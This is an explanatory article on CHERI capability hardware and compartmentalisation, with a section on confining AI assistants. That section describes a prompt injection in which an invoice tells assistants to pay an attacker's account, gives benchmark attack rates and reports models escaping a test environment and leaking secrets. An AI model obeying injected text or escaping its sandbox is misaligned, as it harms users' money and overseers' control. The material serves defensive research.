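A sentry, short for sealed entry, is a sealed capability for code. The jump instruction unseals it while placing it in the program counter. Suppose the library's code fills addresses 40,000 to 60,000, and its decompression function starts at 41,000 with a check on the input's length. With an ordinary code capability, an attacker could jump to 41,200 and skip the check. A sentry for 41,000 allows a jump to that address only. The RVY draft from RISC-V International includes sentries in its stable part, while the general sealing instructions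 are still experimental.

If code could gain authority and then carry on with its own instructions, monotonicity would be worthless. A controlled jump avoids this because the new authority arrives together with new code, at a starting point that the caller did not choose. Watson and colleagues list three forms of it:

- An exception passes control to the operating system's handler, which has its own capabilities.
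- A paired jump takes two sealed capabilities, one for code and one for data, and unseals both only if their types match. An attacker therefore cannot run one component's code on another's data.
- A jump to a sentry unseals only the code capability. The code can then load further capabilities from memory next to its own instructions, which the caller could not read.

### One call into a decompression library

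Suppose the viewer has 5,000 compressed bytes and a 65,536-byte buffer for the image, and calls this function in the library's compartment:

```c
size_t unpack(const uint8_t *in,  size_t in_len,
              uint8_t       *out, size_t out_len);
```

The details vary between systems. On CHERIoT, a small piece of trusted code called the switcher handles the change of compartment:

1. The viewer narrows its capability for the input to exactly 5,000 bytes and removes the permissions to write and to load capabilities. It narrows the output capability to 65,536 bytes and allows only plain data there. The library therefore cannot read neighbouring objects, change the input or pick up a pointer that the viewer left in either buffer.
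2. The viewer jumps to the switcher through a sentry and passes it a sealed capability that identifies `unpack`. Only the switcher can unseal this capability, so the viewer cannot enter the library at any other point or reach its private data.
3. The switcher unseals the capability and saves the viewer's return address and other state on a trusted stack, which neither side can reach. The library cannot change where control will return.
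4. The switcher shortens the stack capability so that it covers only the part of the stack that the viewer has not used, and fills that part with zeros. The library cannot read the viewer's local variables or find old pointers in leftover stack data. Some designs instead give each compartment its own stack.
5. The switcher clears every register that does not carry an argument. Any capability left in a register would otherwise become available to the library.
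6. The library runs. If a malicious image triggers an overflow, the hardware raises an exception. If the image exploits some other kind of bug and the attacker takes over the library, the attacker still has only the library's own capabilities and the two buffers.
7. The library returns through the switcher, which zeroes the stack again, restores the viewer's capabilities and clears every register except those that hold the result. This keeps the library's own data and capabilities from leaking to the viewer.

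The switcher has to find the right trusted stack for each thread (a separate line of execution within a program). It cannot rely on an ordinary register for this, because the library could have changed the register's contents. RVY adds a special register that user code can read but only privileged code can write. This register can hold a sealed capability for the thread's trusted stack, and code that cannot unseal the capability cannot use it.

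### Three ways to build compartments

| | Hybrid compartments | CheriBSD library compartments | CHERIoT compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Any region of code and data | One dynamic library | Code and global variables that the developer groups together |
| Pointers inside | Mostly integers | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| What sets the limits | A manager program | The run-time linker | The loader, from tables fixed at build time |

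In a hybrid compartment, the default data capability limits the memory that code can reach through integer pointers, and the program counter capability limits where it can fetch instructions. Chisnall compares this arrangement to WebAssembly, a format that browsers use to run code in a sandbox. Existing code can run in the compartment with few changes, but its objects are not protected from one another.

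Sharing data is also awkward, because programmers have to mark each pointer that crosses the boundary. Chisnall recalls that an early version of the network tool tcpdump, which protected only the packet buffer and split up the code that used it, required 1,700 lines of changes. When the developers made every pointer a capability instead, they had to change four lines.

### A compartmentalised network stack

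*Enabling Security on the Edge* (Ferraro, Bastoni and colleagues, 2025) describes hybrid compartments built around a network stack, the software that turns a program's data into packets and back. The design is meant for drones and industrial machines. PX4, a widely used drone framework, runs its network code and flight control without isolation, so a buffer overflow in the network code could crash the drone.

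One study used a Morello board running CheriBSD and three pieces of software: iperf3, which measures network speed; F-Stack, a library for the internet protocols; and DPDK, which controls the network card without going through the kernel. A manager called the Intravisor sets up the compartments and passes their requests to the operating system. It can access all the compartments' memory, so it belongs to the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must be correct for the isolation to hold.

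The researchers compared the time for one write to the network, and the total data rate, with ordinary versions that did not use CHERI:

| Layout | Compartments | Extra time per write | Data rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stacks | Two, each with its own application, F-Stack and DPDK | About 125 ns | 658 Mbit/s receiving and 757 sending on each port, unchanged |
| Shared stack, one application | One for the application, one for F-Stack and DPDK | About 200 ns | 941 Mbit/s each way, unchanged |
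| Shared stack, two applications | One for each application, one for F-Stack and DPDK | About 19,000 ns | About 940 Mbit/s each way in total |

The 125 ns is probably a poor measure of how long a write takes. With separate stacks, a write stays inside its compartment, but a compartment has to call the Intravisor to read the clock, so the measurement itself involved a crossing.

The 19,000 ns comes from waiting for a lock. The two applications and F-Stack's main loop had to take turns holding it, and such a lock would probably cause delays without CHERI too. Nothing in the design made the applications share the connection fairly, and when sending, one got 531 Mbit/s and the other 410.

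The unchanged data rates are encouraging, but a gigabit connection is too slow to be a hard test. Sending a 1,500-byte packet takes 12,000 ns at that speed, long enough to hide an extra 200 ns, but would take only 120 ns at 100 Gbit/s. Ferraro and colleagues also discarded about 10% of their timings as outliers, and a drone's designers would want to know about those delays.

Moving F-Stack to CHERI required changing 152 lines, about 1% of its code. The researchers confirmed that an application triggered an exception when it tried to access memory outside its compartment. The study compared the shared stack with a single process that had no internal boundary, so it shows that isolation added little overhead, but not how much overhead it saved compared with using two processes. The TCP/IP code and the driver shared a compartment, so a bug in one could still corrupt the other.

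### Libraries and processes in CheriBSD

CheriBSD can put each dynamic library in its own compartment without changes to the source code. The user selects a special version of the run-time linker, which gives each library capabilities only for the functions and variables it imports. The linker also inserts a short piece of code into every call between libraries to switch compartments.

According to CheriBSD's *Library compartmentalization*, the design assumes "trusted code but untrustworthy execution". An image library such as libpng is trusted until it runs and processes malicious data. This assumption suits the photo viewer, but it doesn't cover libraries written by malicious developers. The linker relies on the library's own declarations, so a malicious developer could declare more than the library needs. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues,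 2026) also describes ways for malicious code to escape from compartments on both systems.

CheriBSD's second model is co-located processes, or co-processes. Several Unix processes share one address space, and capabilities, rather than separate page tables, isolate them from each other. A new system call starts a program in an existing address space and gives it an initial set of capabilities. The two processes can then share a complex data structure by passing one pointer.

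Each co-process has its own open files and other kernel state, as an ordinary process does. Programs cannot create one with `fork`, the Unix call that duplicates a process, because the copy would need the same addresses as the original. Browsers and other programs that use `fork` to start sandboxes quickly would need another method. According to CheriBSD's *Userlevel software compartmentalization (experimental)*, co-processes are in a development branch outside the regular releases.

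### CHERIoT's compartments and audit

CHERIoT has no memory management unit, so capabilities provide all its isolation. Chisnall's *CHERIoT Programmers' Guide* places CHERIoT compartments somewhere between shared libraries and processes. A compartment has its own code and global variables but not its own threads. A thread moves between compartments as it calls their functions.

Each compartment has two tables. The export table lists the functions that other compartments can call, with the number of arguments and the stack space each needs. The import table holds everything outside the compartment that it can reach when the system starts, such as other compartments' functions, hardware devices and shared objects. If the viewer's code contains no call to a function in another compartment, its import table has no entry for that function, so the viewer cannot call it later.

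At start-up, the loader uses the root capabilities to fill in these tables, and a short routine then erases it from memory. No remaining component can access everything:

- The switcher, about 355 instructions long, can reach each thread's registers and stack but no other memory.
- The allocator can reach only the heap.
- The scheduler decides which thread runs next. It could refuse to run a thread, but it cannot read that thread's data.

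Researchers are working on proofs for this trusted code. In *Rigorous Hardware-Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices*, Vijayaraghavan (2025) argues that the loader and the software that installs updates need proofs too.

Fixed import tables make it possible to audit a device before it ships. The linker writes a report of every compartment's imports and exports, and a tool checks the report against rules that the developer has written. The following rule, from Amar and colleagues, requires that exactly one compartment can call the network interface:

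```
count(data.compartment.compartments_calling("NetAPI")) == 1
```

Other rules can check that only the encryption compartment sends data to the network, or that the compartments' memory allowances add up to no more than the heap. In Chisnall's demonstration of a connected light, the report listed the only server and port the light's compartment could contact. An auditor does not need the source code, which manufacturers often lack because they receive components only in compiled form.

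Amar and colleagues apply this to the 2024 attack on liblzma, a compression library. An attacker who had gained the project's trust added code that ran while programs were being linked and replaced a function used by OpenSSH, a remote login program. On CHERIoT, a compartment's code cannot run with the loader's authority, and a new network connection would appear in the audit report. This is a convincing argument, though not an experiment. The audit report lists what compartments can reach at start-up, not the capabilities they pass to each other later, and it cannot show whether a compartment misuses its legitimate access.

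### What a crossing costs

Amar and colleagues measured CHERIoT calls on an FPGA running at 33 MHz:

| Type of call | Processor cycles |
|---|---|
| Ordinary function | 6 |
| Shared library, same compartment | 14 |
| Another compartment, almost no stack use | 209 |
| Another compartment, 256 bytes of stack | 452 |
| Another compartment, 1 KiB of stack to clear for each side | 1,284 |

Clearing the stack takes most of the cycles in the last two rows. Separate stacks would avoid much of this work but use more memory, which is scarce on small chips. Amar and colleagues compare the 452 cycles to an ordinary system call that does nothing. Even their worst case takes fewer cycles than Donky, an earlier scheme for isolating code within a process, which takes 2,136.

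The University of Cambridge reports that, on larger processors, communication between co-processes was 10 to 100 times as fast as between ordinary processes in early measurements on an FPGA. *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities* (2023) tested two applications on a real Morello chip and found overheads similar to those of other ways to isolate code within an address space. CHERI's speed advantage is therefore clearer over separate processes than over these alternatives.

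CHERI can also avoid copying. Programs in separate processes often have to pack up their data, copy it through the kernel and unpack it. Chisnall says that Apple's XPC, a system for calls between processes on macOS, copies data seven times. A CHERI program can pass a pointer instead, and the receiver needs at most one copy if it does not trust the sender. Chisnall expects this to make some whole-system tasks 1,000 times as fast, but he gave no measurements. He would like to see a direct comparison between CHERIoT and a conventional system with equally strong isolation.

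Developers can roughly estimate how much their own programs benefit from crossing between libraries without involving the kernel. CheriBSD has a test setting that adds a system call to every crossing, which simulates a design where the kernel handles each one.

### Where to divide existing software

How often a program crosses a boundary can matter more than how long each crossing takes. If the photo viewer decompresses an image with one CHERIoT call, the 209 cycles are negligible. But if it makes a separate call for each of the 65,536 bytes, the crossings alone take 13.7 million cycles, or about 0.4 seconds at 33 MHz.

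Existing library boundaries are a convenient place to divide a program, but most libraries assume that their callers are friendly. On CHERIoT, developers usually put a wrapper around such a library to check what comes in and to recover from errors. Amar and colleagues report how much code this took:

| Component | Original size | Added for isolation |
|---|---|---|
| FreeRTOS TCP/IP stack | About 25,000 lines | 1,700 lines |
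| BearSSL, an encryption library | About 30,000 lines | 624 lines |
| Reference software for a TPM, a security chip | 60,000 lines | One annotation |

The TPM software needed so little extra code because its designers had already assumed that callers might be hostile. Chisnall puts the usual increase at 1% to 3%. BearSSL needed 2%, but the TCP/IP stack needed nearly 7%. Amar and colleagues regard the stack's figure as an upper bound because the stack is complex and keeps a lot of state.

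The 2023 Morello study found that the engineering effort can be quite low if developers are willing to give up some security and the ability to use many compartments.

### Unsafe interfaces

A compartment's bounds do not guarantee that its output is correct. If an attacker controls the decompression library, it can return a length of 70,000 for a buffer of 65,536 bytes. A viewer that uses this length without checking it will cause an exception when it reads past the end of the buffer. The library could also return a well-formed image with false contents, which no hardware check can detect.

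The library also has to check the pointers it receives, because a caller could crash it by passing an invalid pointer or one that covers fewer bytes than the caller claims. CHERIoT provides functions that check a pointer's validity, length and permissions in about 44 cycles.

Checking once may not be enough if another thread can change the data afterwards. A malicious caller could pass a valid length, wait for the library to check it and then replace it with a larger one. The general remedy is to copy the data first and check the copy, which loses some of the speed gained by sharing.

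A caller could also free a buffer while the library is using it. CHERIoT's protection for freed memory would then cause an exception inside the library. To prevent this, the library can place a claim on the buffer, and the allocator will not release the memory until the claim ends. Making and releasing a full claim takes about 3,700 cycles. A short-lived claim, which lasts only until the thread's next compartment call or short-lived claim, takes 182 cycles.

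### Capabilities kept too long

Suppose the library saves its capability for the output buffer in a global variable. The viewer later reuses the buffer for a private message. When the viewer next calls the library, the library can read the message through the saved capability, which is still valid.

The viewer can prevent this by removing the capability's global permission before passing it to the library. On CHERIoT, the library can then store the capability only on the stack, which the switcher clears when the library returns. Earlier CHERI designs also had this permission, but removing it restricts only the pointer that the caller passes. If that pointer leads to a linked list, the library can still save pointers to the later items. CHERIoT adds a permission whose removal extends the restriction to every capability the library loads through the first one.

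Some libraries need to keep a pointer to a buffer between calls, so the caller cannot use this restriction with them. The caller can instead free the buffer when the work is done and rely on revocation to disable the library's copies of the pointer.

### Denial of service and recovery

A compartment can do harm by using up resources, even without reading anyone's data. CHERIoT gives compartments memory quotas, so a faulty decompressor cannot fill the whole heap. But if a shared encryption service allocates memory for each connection from its own quota, one hostile caller can open connections until none are left for the others. The service can instead ask callers to pass a capability that lets it allocate from their quotas. Callers should remove the global permission from this capability, or the service could keep it and continue allocating from their quotas.

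When CHERI stops a bad access, the component that made it may still be unable to continue. By default, CHERIoT's switcher abandons the call and returns control to the caller, which takes 109 cycles. This works well for a decompressor, since each image is a separate job. A component that keeps important state can define a handler to repair the damage or restart the whole compartment. In complex cases, the restart has four steps:

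1. Block new calls into the compartment.
2. Force out any threads that are still inside.
3. Free all its heap memory.
4. Reset its global variables to their original values.

Amar and colleagues tested this confinement on a simulated internet device with 13 compartments and 243 KB of memory in use. They deliberately added a bug that let a malformed network packet crash the TCP/IP stack. The stack restarted in 0.27 seconds while the rest of the system kept running, but the application needed another 12 seconds to set up its encrypted connection again.

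A mistake in the handler could leave the compartment in a bad state, which an attacker might exploit. An attacker who can resend the same packet after each restart could also keep the device offline indefinitely. Amar and colleagues regard both as general limits of this kind of recovery, not specific to CHERIoT.

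## What compartments can do for an AI system with plugins

An AI assistant is mostly ordinary software. A language model produces text, and the programs around it load the model, prepare its input and carry out the actions specified in that text. These programs can have the same kinds of bugs as the photo viewer's image library, and they often hold passwords and private messages.

### The software around the model

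*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant handles a request. A program called the agent runtime sends the model the user's message, the earlier conversation and descriptions of the available tools. If the model outputs a call to a tool, such as one that sends email, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

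Much of this software is native code, meaning machine instructions compiled in advance from languages such as C and C++:

| Part | What it does | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Inference runtime | Performs the model's calculations | Native code, often started from Python |
| Model-file parser | Loads the weights, the numbers a model learned in training | Native code |
| Document and media parsers | Turn PDFs, images and videos into input for the model | Native code |
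| Tool plugins | Search the web, send email, run commands | Python or JavaScript, often with native libraries |
| Credential store | Holds passwords and keys to online services | Files, or data in the runtime's memory |
| Logs | Record conversations and tool results | Files |

Agent frameworks typically run all their agents and tools in one process, according to *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026). Pirch and colleagues examined four popular assistants and found that, in all of them, the code that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the code that processed input. Some plugins are malicious from the start. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of them for OpenClaw, one of the four assistants.

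The native parts have had the kind of bug that CHERI is designed to stop. *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in the model-file parser of llama.cpp, a C and C++ program for running language models. The parser miscalculated a size, reserved too small a buffer, and wrote at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the buffer's end. An earlier fix for a similar bug in the same source file had missed some cases. *CVE-2026-43629* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes another overflow, in the code that reloads a saved session. An attacker who could plant a file in the right folder could run code or corrupt the model's weights.

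### One malicious document

Attackers could take over vLLM, a server program for language models, by using media files to exploit two bugs. An invalid image produced an error message that revealed an address in the server's memory. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, this reduced the guesses needed to find the right location from 4 billion to about 8. A malicious video then overflowed a buffer in a native decoder and ran the attacker's commands. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and notes that a default installation required no login.

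Suppose an assistant uses a PDF parser written in C that runs in the same process as the agent runtime, an email plugin and the user's keys. An attacker sends the user a PDF that makes the parser write past the end of a buffer. The table shows what happens to the overflow, and what the attacker could reach after taking over the parser in this or any other way.

| Protection | The overflow | What a captured parser can reach |
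|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | The whole process, and every file and connection the process may use |
| Memory tagging | Usually fails, but succeeds if the tags match | The same as with no protection |
| CHERI bounds only | Fails | Everything its capabilities lead to, and the process's files and connections |
| CHERI compartment | Fails | The PDF, the output buffer and the parser's own working memory |

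With only CHERI bounds, the malicious PDF causes an exception. The exception is much better than a takeover, but it would normally stop the whole assistant, including its work for other users.

Bounds help less if the attacker already controls the parser's code, for example because its developer was malicious. Such code cannot forge pointers, but the pointers it legitimately holds may lead to valuable data. *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the CheriBSD kernel. A malicious graphics driver could follow valid capabilities to the record of the process that called it and give that process administrator rights by setting its user ID to zero.

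In the compartment, the parser receives only the PDF and one output buffer, with the same restrictions as the photo viewer's image library. It must also be unable to make system calls, or the attacker could make the kernel open the file that holds the keys. With these restrictions, the attacker can still read a document they wrote, return false text or keep the parser running forever. The agent runtime therefore needs a time limit as well as the usual check on the result's length.

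This outcome depends on the parser being unable to reach other capabilities. Guzairov and colleagues developed a technique that finds every capability reachable from a given starting point on CheriBSD and Morello Linux. A developer could use a similar technique to check that the parser can access only those two buffers.

### When the model misuses a permitted tool

A PDF can also do harm without exploiting the parser. Suppose it is an invoice with a line in small print that tells AI assistants to pay a different bank account. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in data that the model reads. If the model follows it, the following happens:

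1. The parser copies the text into its output buffer and stays within bounds.
2. The runtime adds the text to the conversation and passes the model a valid pointer to it.
3. The model produces a request to pay the attacker's account.
4. The runtime calls the payment plugin through an entry point it is allowed to use, with a valid pointer to the account number.
5. The plugin pays the money, using its own credentials.

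Every capability in this sequence is valid, and every access stays within its bounds. The processor treats the account number as a string of bytes, and CHERI has no rule about whose account it should be. This is a confused deputy problem, but the confusion is about what the text means, which the hardware does not examine.

People or software above the hardware must decide which tools a task needs, where the recipient's details may come from, which payments a person must approve and when the permission ends. CHERI can enforce the choice of tools, because a compartment without a capability for the payment plugin cannot call it. Enforcing the other decisions requires software that inspects each request. Alhindi points to CaMeL, a system that records where each value came from, so that a policy can refuse a payment if the recipient's details came from an email.

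Alhindi measured how much withholding unnecessary tools protects AI agents from attack. The experiment used seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Like CHERI, seL4 controls access through capabilities, but it stores them in tables that only the kernel can change. Each agent ran in a separate protection domain, which resembles a process that starts with no access to anything else. The 249 test cases came from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, and hid instructions in banking and workplace-chat data. The attacks succeeded in 48% of cases when the agent had access to every tool function, and in 7% when it had access only to the functions its task needed.

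All the attacks that still succeeded used functions that the task needed. In about half of them, the agent had permission to pay a bill and sent the money to the attacker instead. Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attack required. The script succeeded in 248 cases with every function available and in 67 with the restricted set. A CHERI system that withheld the same functions should block the same calls and let the same attacks through.

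These figures are close to a best case, because Alhindi took the list of necessary functions from the benchmark's own solutions. The restrictions may also have made the agent less useful. Without any attack, it completed 58% of its tasks, compared with 68% when it had every function. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test with only 37 tasks could easily miss a real loss.

Limiting what a parser can return may help more. In a second experiment, Alhindi built a team of five agents that processed invoices and paid suppliers. A malicious email contained a genuine invoice and a note telling AI assistants to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and the agent changed the account in 7. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the email with a small program, without a model, that returned only four fields, including the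 invoice number and the total. In 40 more runs, no part of the note reached any agent.

The PDF parser could likewise return a few fixed fields instead of a page of text. The narrow output buffer would then help against some prompt injections as well as memory errors. The values might still be false, and this method does not work if the user wants a summary of the document.

Before running the system, Alhindi had predicted the attack's path from the list of capabilities each agent held. Alhindi applied Meta's Rule of Two, under which an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted input, reaching private data, and changing things or sending data out. Each of the five agents followed the rule on its own, but four broke it once the analysis counted the text they could receive from one another. CHERIoT's audit reports might support a similar analysis, since they list what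 each compartment can reach at start-up.

### Other ways to confine an agent

Developers usually put an agent in a container, which gives a group of processes a restricted view of the system but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine provides stronger separation because it has its own kernel and runs under a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer among several operating systems. Alhindi objects that both put one boundary around the whole agent, so every tool inside has the same authority. An attacker inside the container can still use a stolen key if the container is allowed to contact the service that accepts it.

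The boundary can also fail. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a 2024 flaw in runc, a program that many container systems use, that let a malicious container reach the host's files. Alhindi recounts how OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in the software that fetched packages for them. CHERIoT's core isolation depends on roughly 350 trusted instructions, compared with the millions of lines of code in Linux (QCon London, 2026). This comparison somewhat favours CHERIoT, because it runs on microcontrollers and provides much less than Linux does.

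seL4 is also small, at about 10,000 lines, and has machine-checked proofs that it keeps components apart. Alhindi's prototype ran in an emulator, in a configuration that those proofs do not cover. seL4 also does not stop memory errors inside a component. The tools in the prototype are C programs, and Alhindi's design trusts them to work correctly. CHERI could protect such tools from overflows while seL4 kept them apart.

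Other systems apply capability rules in the agent's software. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, which removes an agent's access to a resource when the agent no longer needs it. In one example, a coding agent has to change a second file to finish a repair. PORTICO gives it a temporary handle for that file and cancels the handle once the tests pass. In controlled experiments, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse an old handle, while a version without cancellation allowed all 10. Cancelling a handle resembles CHERI's revocation, except that the end of a subtask triggers it instead of a call to `free`. The experiments were small, and the protection depends on someone correctly describing what the task needs.

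*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, in which the model writes short programs in the programming language Scala and the compiler rejects any that use capabilities they have not received. Secret files arrive in a wrapper, and the agent's code can process their contents only with functions that have no access to files or the network. If the code prints a secret, the model receives asterisks in its place.

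Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models and found no leaks when the wrapper was on. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Agents using TACIT did slightly better than usual on customer-service tasks and slightly worse on programming tasks. TACIT does not control outside programs that the agent starts, and its rules hold only if the software beneath them is memory-safe. CHERI could help meet that requirement, since language runtimes often contain a lot of C and C++.

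| Approach | What it usually confines | What enforces the limits | Stops overflows inside the confined part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | A whole agent and its tools | The host's kernel | No |
| Virtual machine | A whole agent and its operating system | A hypervisor and page protection | No |
| seL4 | One agent or tool | A small kernel | No |
| CHERI compartment | One library or plugin | The processor and some trusted software | Yes |
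| PORTICO | Each tool call, for a limited time | A monitor between the model and its tools | No |
| TACIT | Each program the model writes | The Scala compiler and a library | Scala already prevents most |

Rashidi's survey of 39 papers on AI agent security found that researchers almost never compare isolation systems and capability systems on the same benchmark, so nobody can yet rank these approaches by experiment. The survey also shows that handwritten policies can be fragile. One team tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found ways around 69% to 99% of them, depending on the type of bypass.

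### GPUs, interpreters and compiled scripts

Large models usually run on GPUs (graphics processors) or other accelerators, which execute their own instructions without checks by a CHERI processor. They also use direct memory access, which lets a device read and write main memory without going through the processor. Morello prevents accelerators from writing valid capabilities, so they cannot forge pointers, but a faulty or malicious task on an accelerator might still read a key or overwrite data. Servers often restrict devices to certain pages of memory, but this does not protect buffers on the same page from one another.

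*Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Cheng, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) puts a circuit called CapChecker between an accelerator and memory. The processor sends CapChecker the capabilities for the buffers that a task may use, and CapChecker checks each memory access against them. The accelerators needed no changes, and the average slowdown was 1.4%. One of the benchmarks, backprop, represents part of training a model on chips from the AI company Cerebras. CapChecker does not cover GPUs or Google's TPUs because they manage memory in more complicated ways, and it relies on trusted drivers to prevent use-after-free errors.

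CapChecker can also hold only a fixed number of capabilities. *All-Caps!* (Stark, Markettos and Moore, 2026) proposes capabilities that untrusted devices can store themselves. A cryptographic check replaces the validity tag, and deleting a key revokes every capability that depends on it. Stark and colleagues report that their system works with a full operating system and reaches the hardware's maximum throughput.

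CHERI can also go inside the GPU. In *CHERI-SIMT*, Naylor, Joannou and colleagues (2026) added it to a small research GPU. The main obstacle was that a GPU has a huge number of registers, and capabilities would double their size. But threads that run together often hold capabilities with the same bounds and permissions, so the GPU can store this information once for the whole group. This reduced the extra register storage from 103% to 14%. The benchmarks needed no source changes and ran 1.6% slower on average, while versions with Rust's software bounds checks ran 34% slower. The prototype has one 32-bit core, whereas Nvidia's GA100 has up to 128 comparable units, so it is still unclear how well CHERI would work across a full-sized GPU.

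A GPU's driver, the software that controls it, is large and usually runs inside the kernel, where a bug can expose the whole system. On a Morello board, Metzger and colleagues moved the driver into an ordinary process, which slowed computing tasks by 7.9% on average. Using a CHERI compartment instead reduced the slowdown to 6%. Most of the security benefit therefore came from taking the driver out of the kernel, and CHERI somewhat reduced the slowdown from doing so.

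A Python plugin accesses memory through its interpreter, usually a C program, rather than using hardware pointers directly. The interpreter holds capabilities for every object in the program. CHERI can protect the interpreter from its own memory errors, and Watson (2024) includes language runtimes among the C and C++ software that CHERI can harden. But if two plugins share an interpreter, the processor cannot distinguish their memory accesses. Confining them separately would require running an interpreter for each in its own compartment, as Alhindi did with seL4, and this uses more memory.

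Just-in-time compilers, which turn scripts into machine code while the program runs, must be able to write code and then execute it. An attacker who takes over the compiler can create new instructions, but those instructions can use only the capabilities available to them, so a compartment limits the damage. Within the compartment, protection depends on how the compiler represents pointers. If its code reaches every script object through one wide capability, CHERI cannot keep those objects apart.

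These experiments cover separate pieces, and nobody appears to have published an evaluation of a complete AI assistant, or of an inference server such as vLLM, on CHERI. Jim Wallace has argued in an article for the CHERI Alliance for using CHERI to contain compromised AI components, but the PDF example above remains a prediction from CHERI's general rules. Researchers could start without new chips, because Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, released a detailed processor simulator that boots CheriBSD and runs programs the user supplies.

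### AI-driven exploit finding

AI models now find memory errors and help turn them into working attacks. Davis (2026) argues in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* that this strengthens the case for CHERI. The vulnerability was a stack overflow in FreeBSD's kernel that let an attacker take control of a machine over the network. CheriBSD contains the same code, and a Cambridge researcher reproduced the first step of the attack there. The processor stopped the overflow before it corrupted any memory. The kernel still crashed, so an attacker could force a reboot but could not take over the machine.

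This is one bug, and Davis thinks it is unclear whether AI has radically changed bug finding or is another technique that finds bugs in places earlier tools missed, as automated testing once did.

The argument is strongest against defences that depend on secrets or chance, which CHERI's bounds checks do not. An attacker with an AI model can study a copy of the software and look for a leak that makes guessing unnecessary, as the vLLM error message nearly did. Calif's AI-assisted macOS exploit also worked despite memory tagging.

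However, AI also helps defenders, as Chrome's recent run of security fixes shows. It could also make it cheaper to rewrite old C code in Rust, and Rust needs no new processor. AI may weaken the case for CHERI in programs that developers can realistically rewrite. The case is stronger for code that nobody will rewrite soon and for plugins that arrive already compiled.

Attackers can also use the same tools on bugs that don't break any pointer rules, such as a missing permission check or a compartment that trusts its caller too much. If CHERI made memory errors much less useful to attackers, they would probably focus more on these bugs.

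## What has been measured: protection, speed, chip area and porting effort

### Microsoft's review of its own bugs

The best-known figure for CHERI's protection comes from the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of vulnerabilities in the company's products. In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) reviewed every memory-safety vulnerability reported to the center in 2019 and concluded that CHERI, combined with other mitigations, would have deterministically stopped at least two thirds of them.

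This estimate is theoretical. Morello boards had not yet shipped, so Joly and colleagues worked from version 7 of the CHERI specification and ran CheriBSD in an emulator. They also made three assumptions that people who quote the figure often leave out.

The most important assumption behind the 67% figure is that the system has temporal safety. Microsoft (2022), drawing on the same analysis, put the share of vulnerabilities mitigated at only about 43% for spatial safety combined with existing mitigations. Revocation, which provides temporal safety, presumably accounts for most of the difference, which is more than a third of the 67%. Cornucopia, a revocation system for CHERI, was still a research prototype in 2020.

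Microsoft's estimate also assumes that software follows the usual practice of clearing memory before using it, as Watson and colleagues explain in their 2024 overview. CHERI does not normally stop a program from reading old data in memory it has just received. Finally, the estimate counts a crash as successful protection, which Watson and colleagues acknowledge is debatable, since an attacker can still do harm by crashing a server at will.

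Farrow (2022), in *Redesigning Hardware to Support Security*, overstated this figure, writing that, according to Microsoft, CHERI with use-after-free checking "reduced software vulnerabilities by 67%". Microsoft had not deployed CHERI, so there was no reduction to measure, and the sample contained only memory-safety bugs. If those make up about 70% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities, as the company reported in 2019, 67% of them would be roughly 47% of the total, which would still be a large share for a single defence.

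A second estimate, for open-source desktop software, comes from *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (Watson, Laurie and Richardson, 2021). The study was done at Capabilities Limited, a Cambridge spin-out company, with UK government funding. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board* gives the result as 74% of past vulnerabilities, without separating the part that depends on temporal safety. This is weaker evidence than Microsoft's review because Watson is one of CHERI's main designers. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, both estimates needed experimental validation on Morello.

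### Fuzz testing with CHERI

Fuzzing runs a program on many random or malformed inputs and records which ones make it fail. It can miss an overflow that changes a neighbouring variable, because the program may keep running normally. Testers therefore often use AddressSanitizer, a compiler feature that surrounds each object with a "red zone" and stops the program if it touches one. For small heap objects, these zones are typically 16 to 32 bytes long. AddressSanitizer misses an overflow that jumps over the red zone and lands in another object.

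Machu, Butcher and colleagues, in *Secure by Design Principles*, compared this method with CHERI. They work for AdaCore, which makes tools for safety-critical software. They wrote small faulty functions in C and in Ada, a language with built-in bounds checks, and fuzzed each for up to five minutes on an ordinary x86 processor and on a Morello board running CheriBSD. The results for C were:

| Bug | x86 with AddressSanitizer | Morello |
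|---|---|---|
| Overflow of a stack or heap buffer | Detected | Detected |
| Overflow that jumps over the red zone | Missed | Detected |
| Freeing the same block twice | Detected | Detected only with revocation after every `free` |
| Use after free | Detected | Detected only with revocation after every `free` |
| Overflow from an array into the rest of its structure | Missed | Missed |

With CheriBSD's normal settings, the fuzzer missed both temporal bugs because a pointer to freed memory keeps working until the next sweep. The last bug is the overflow between fields described earlier. Machu and colleagues tried the compiler option that narrows a pointer's bounds to a single field, but ran into a compiler bug.

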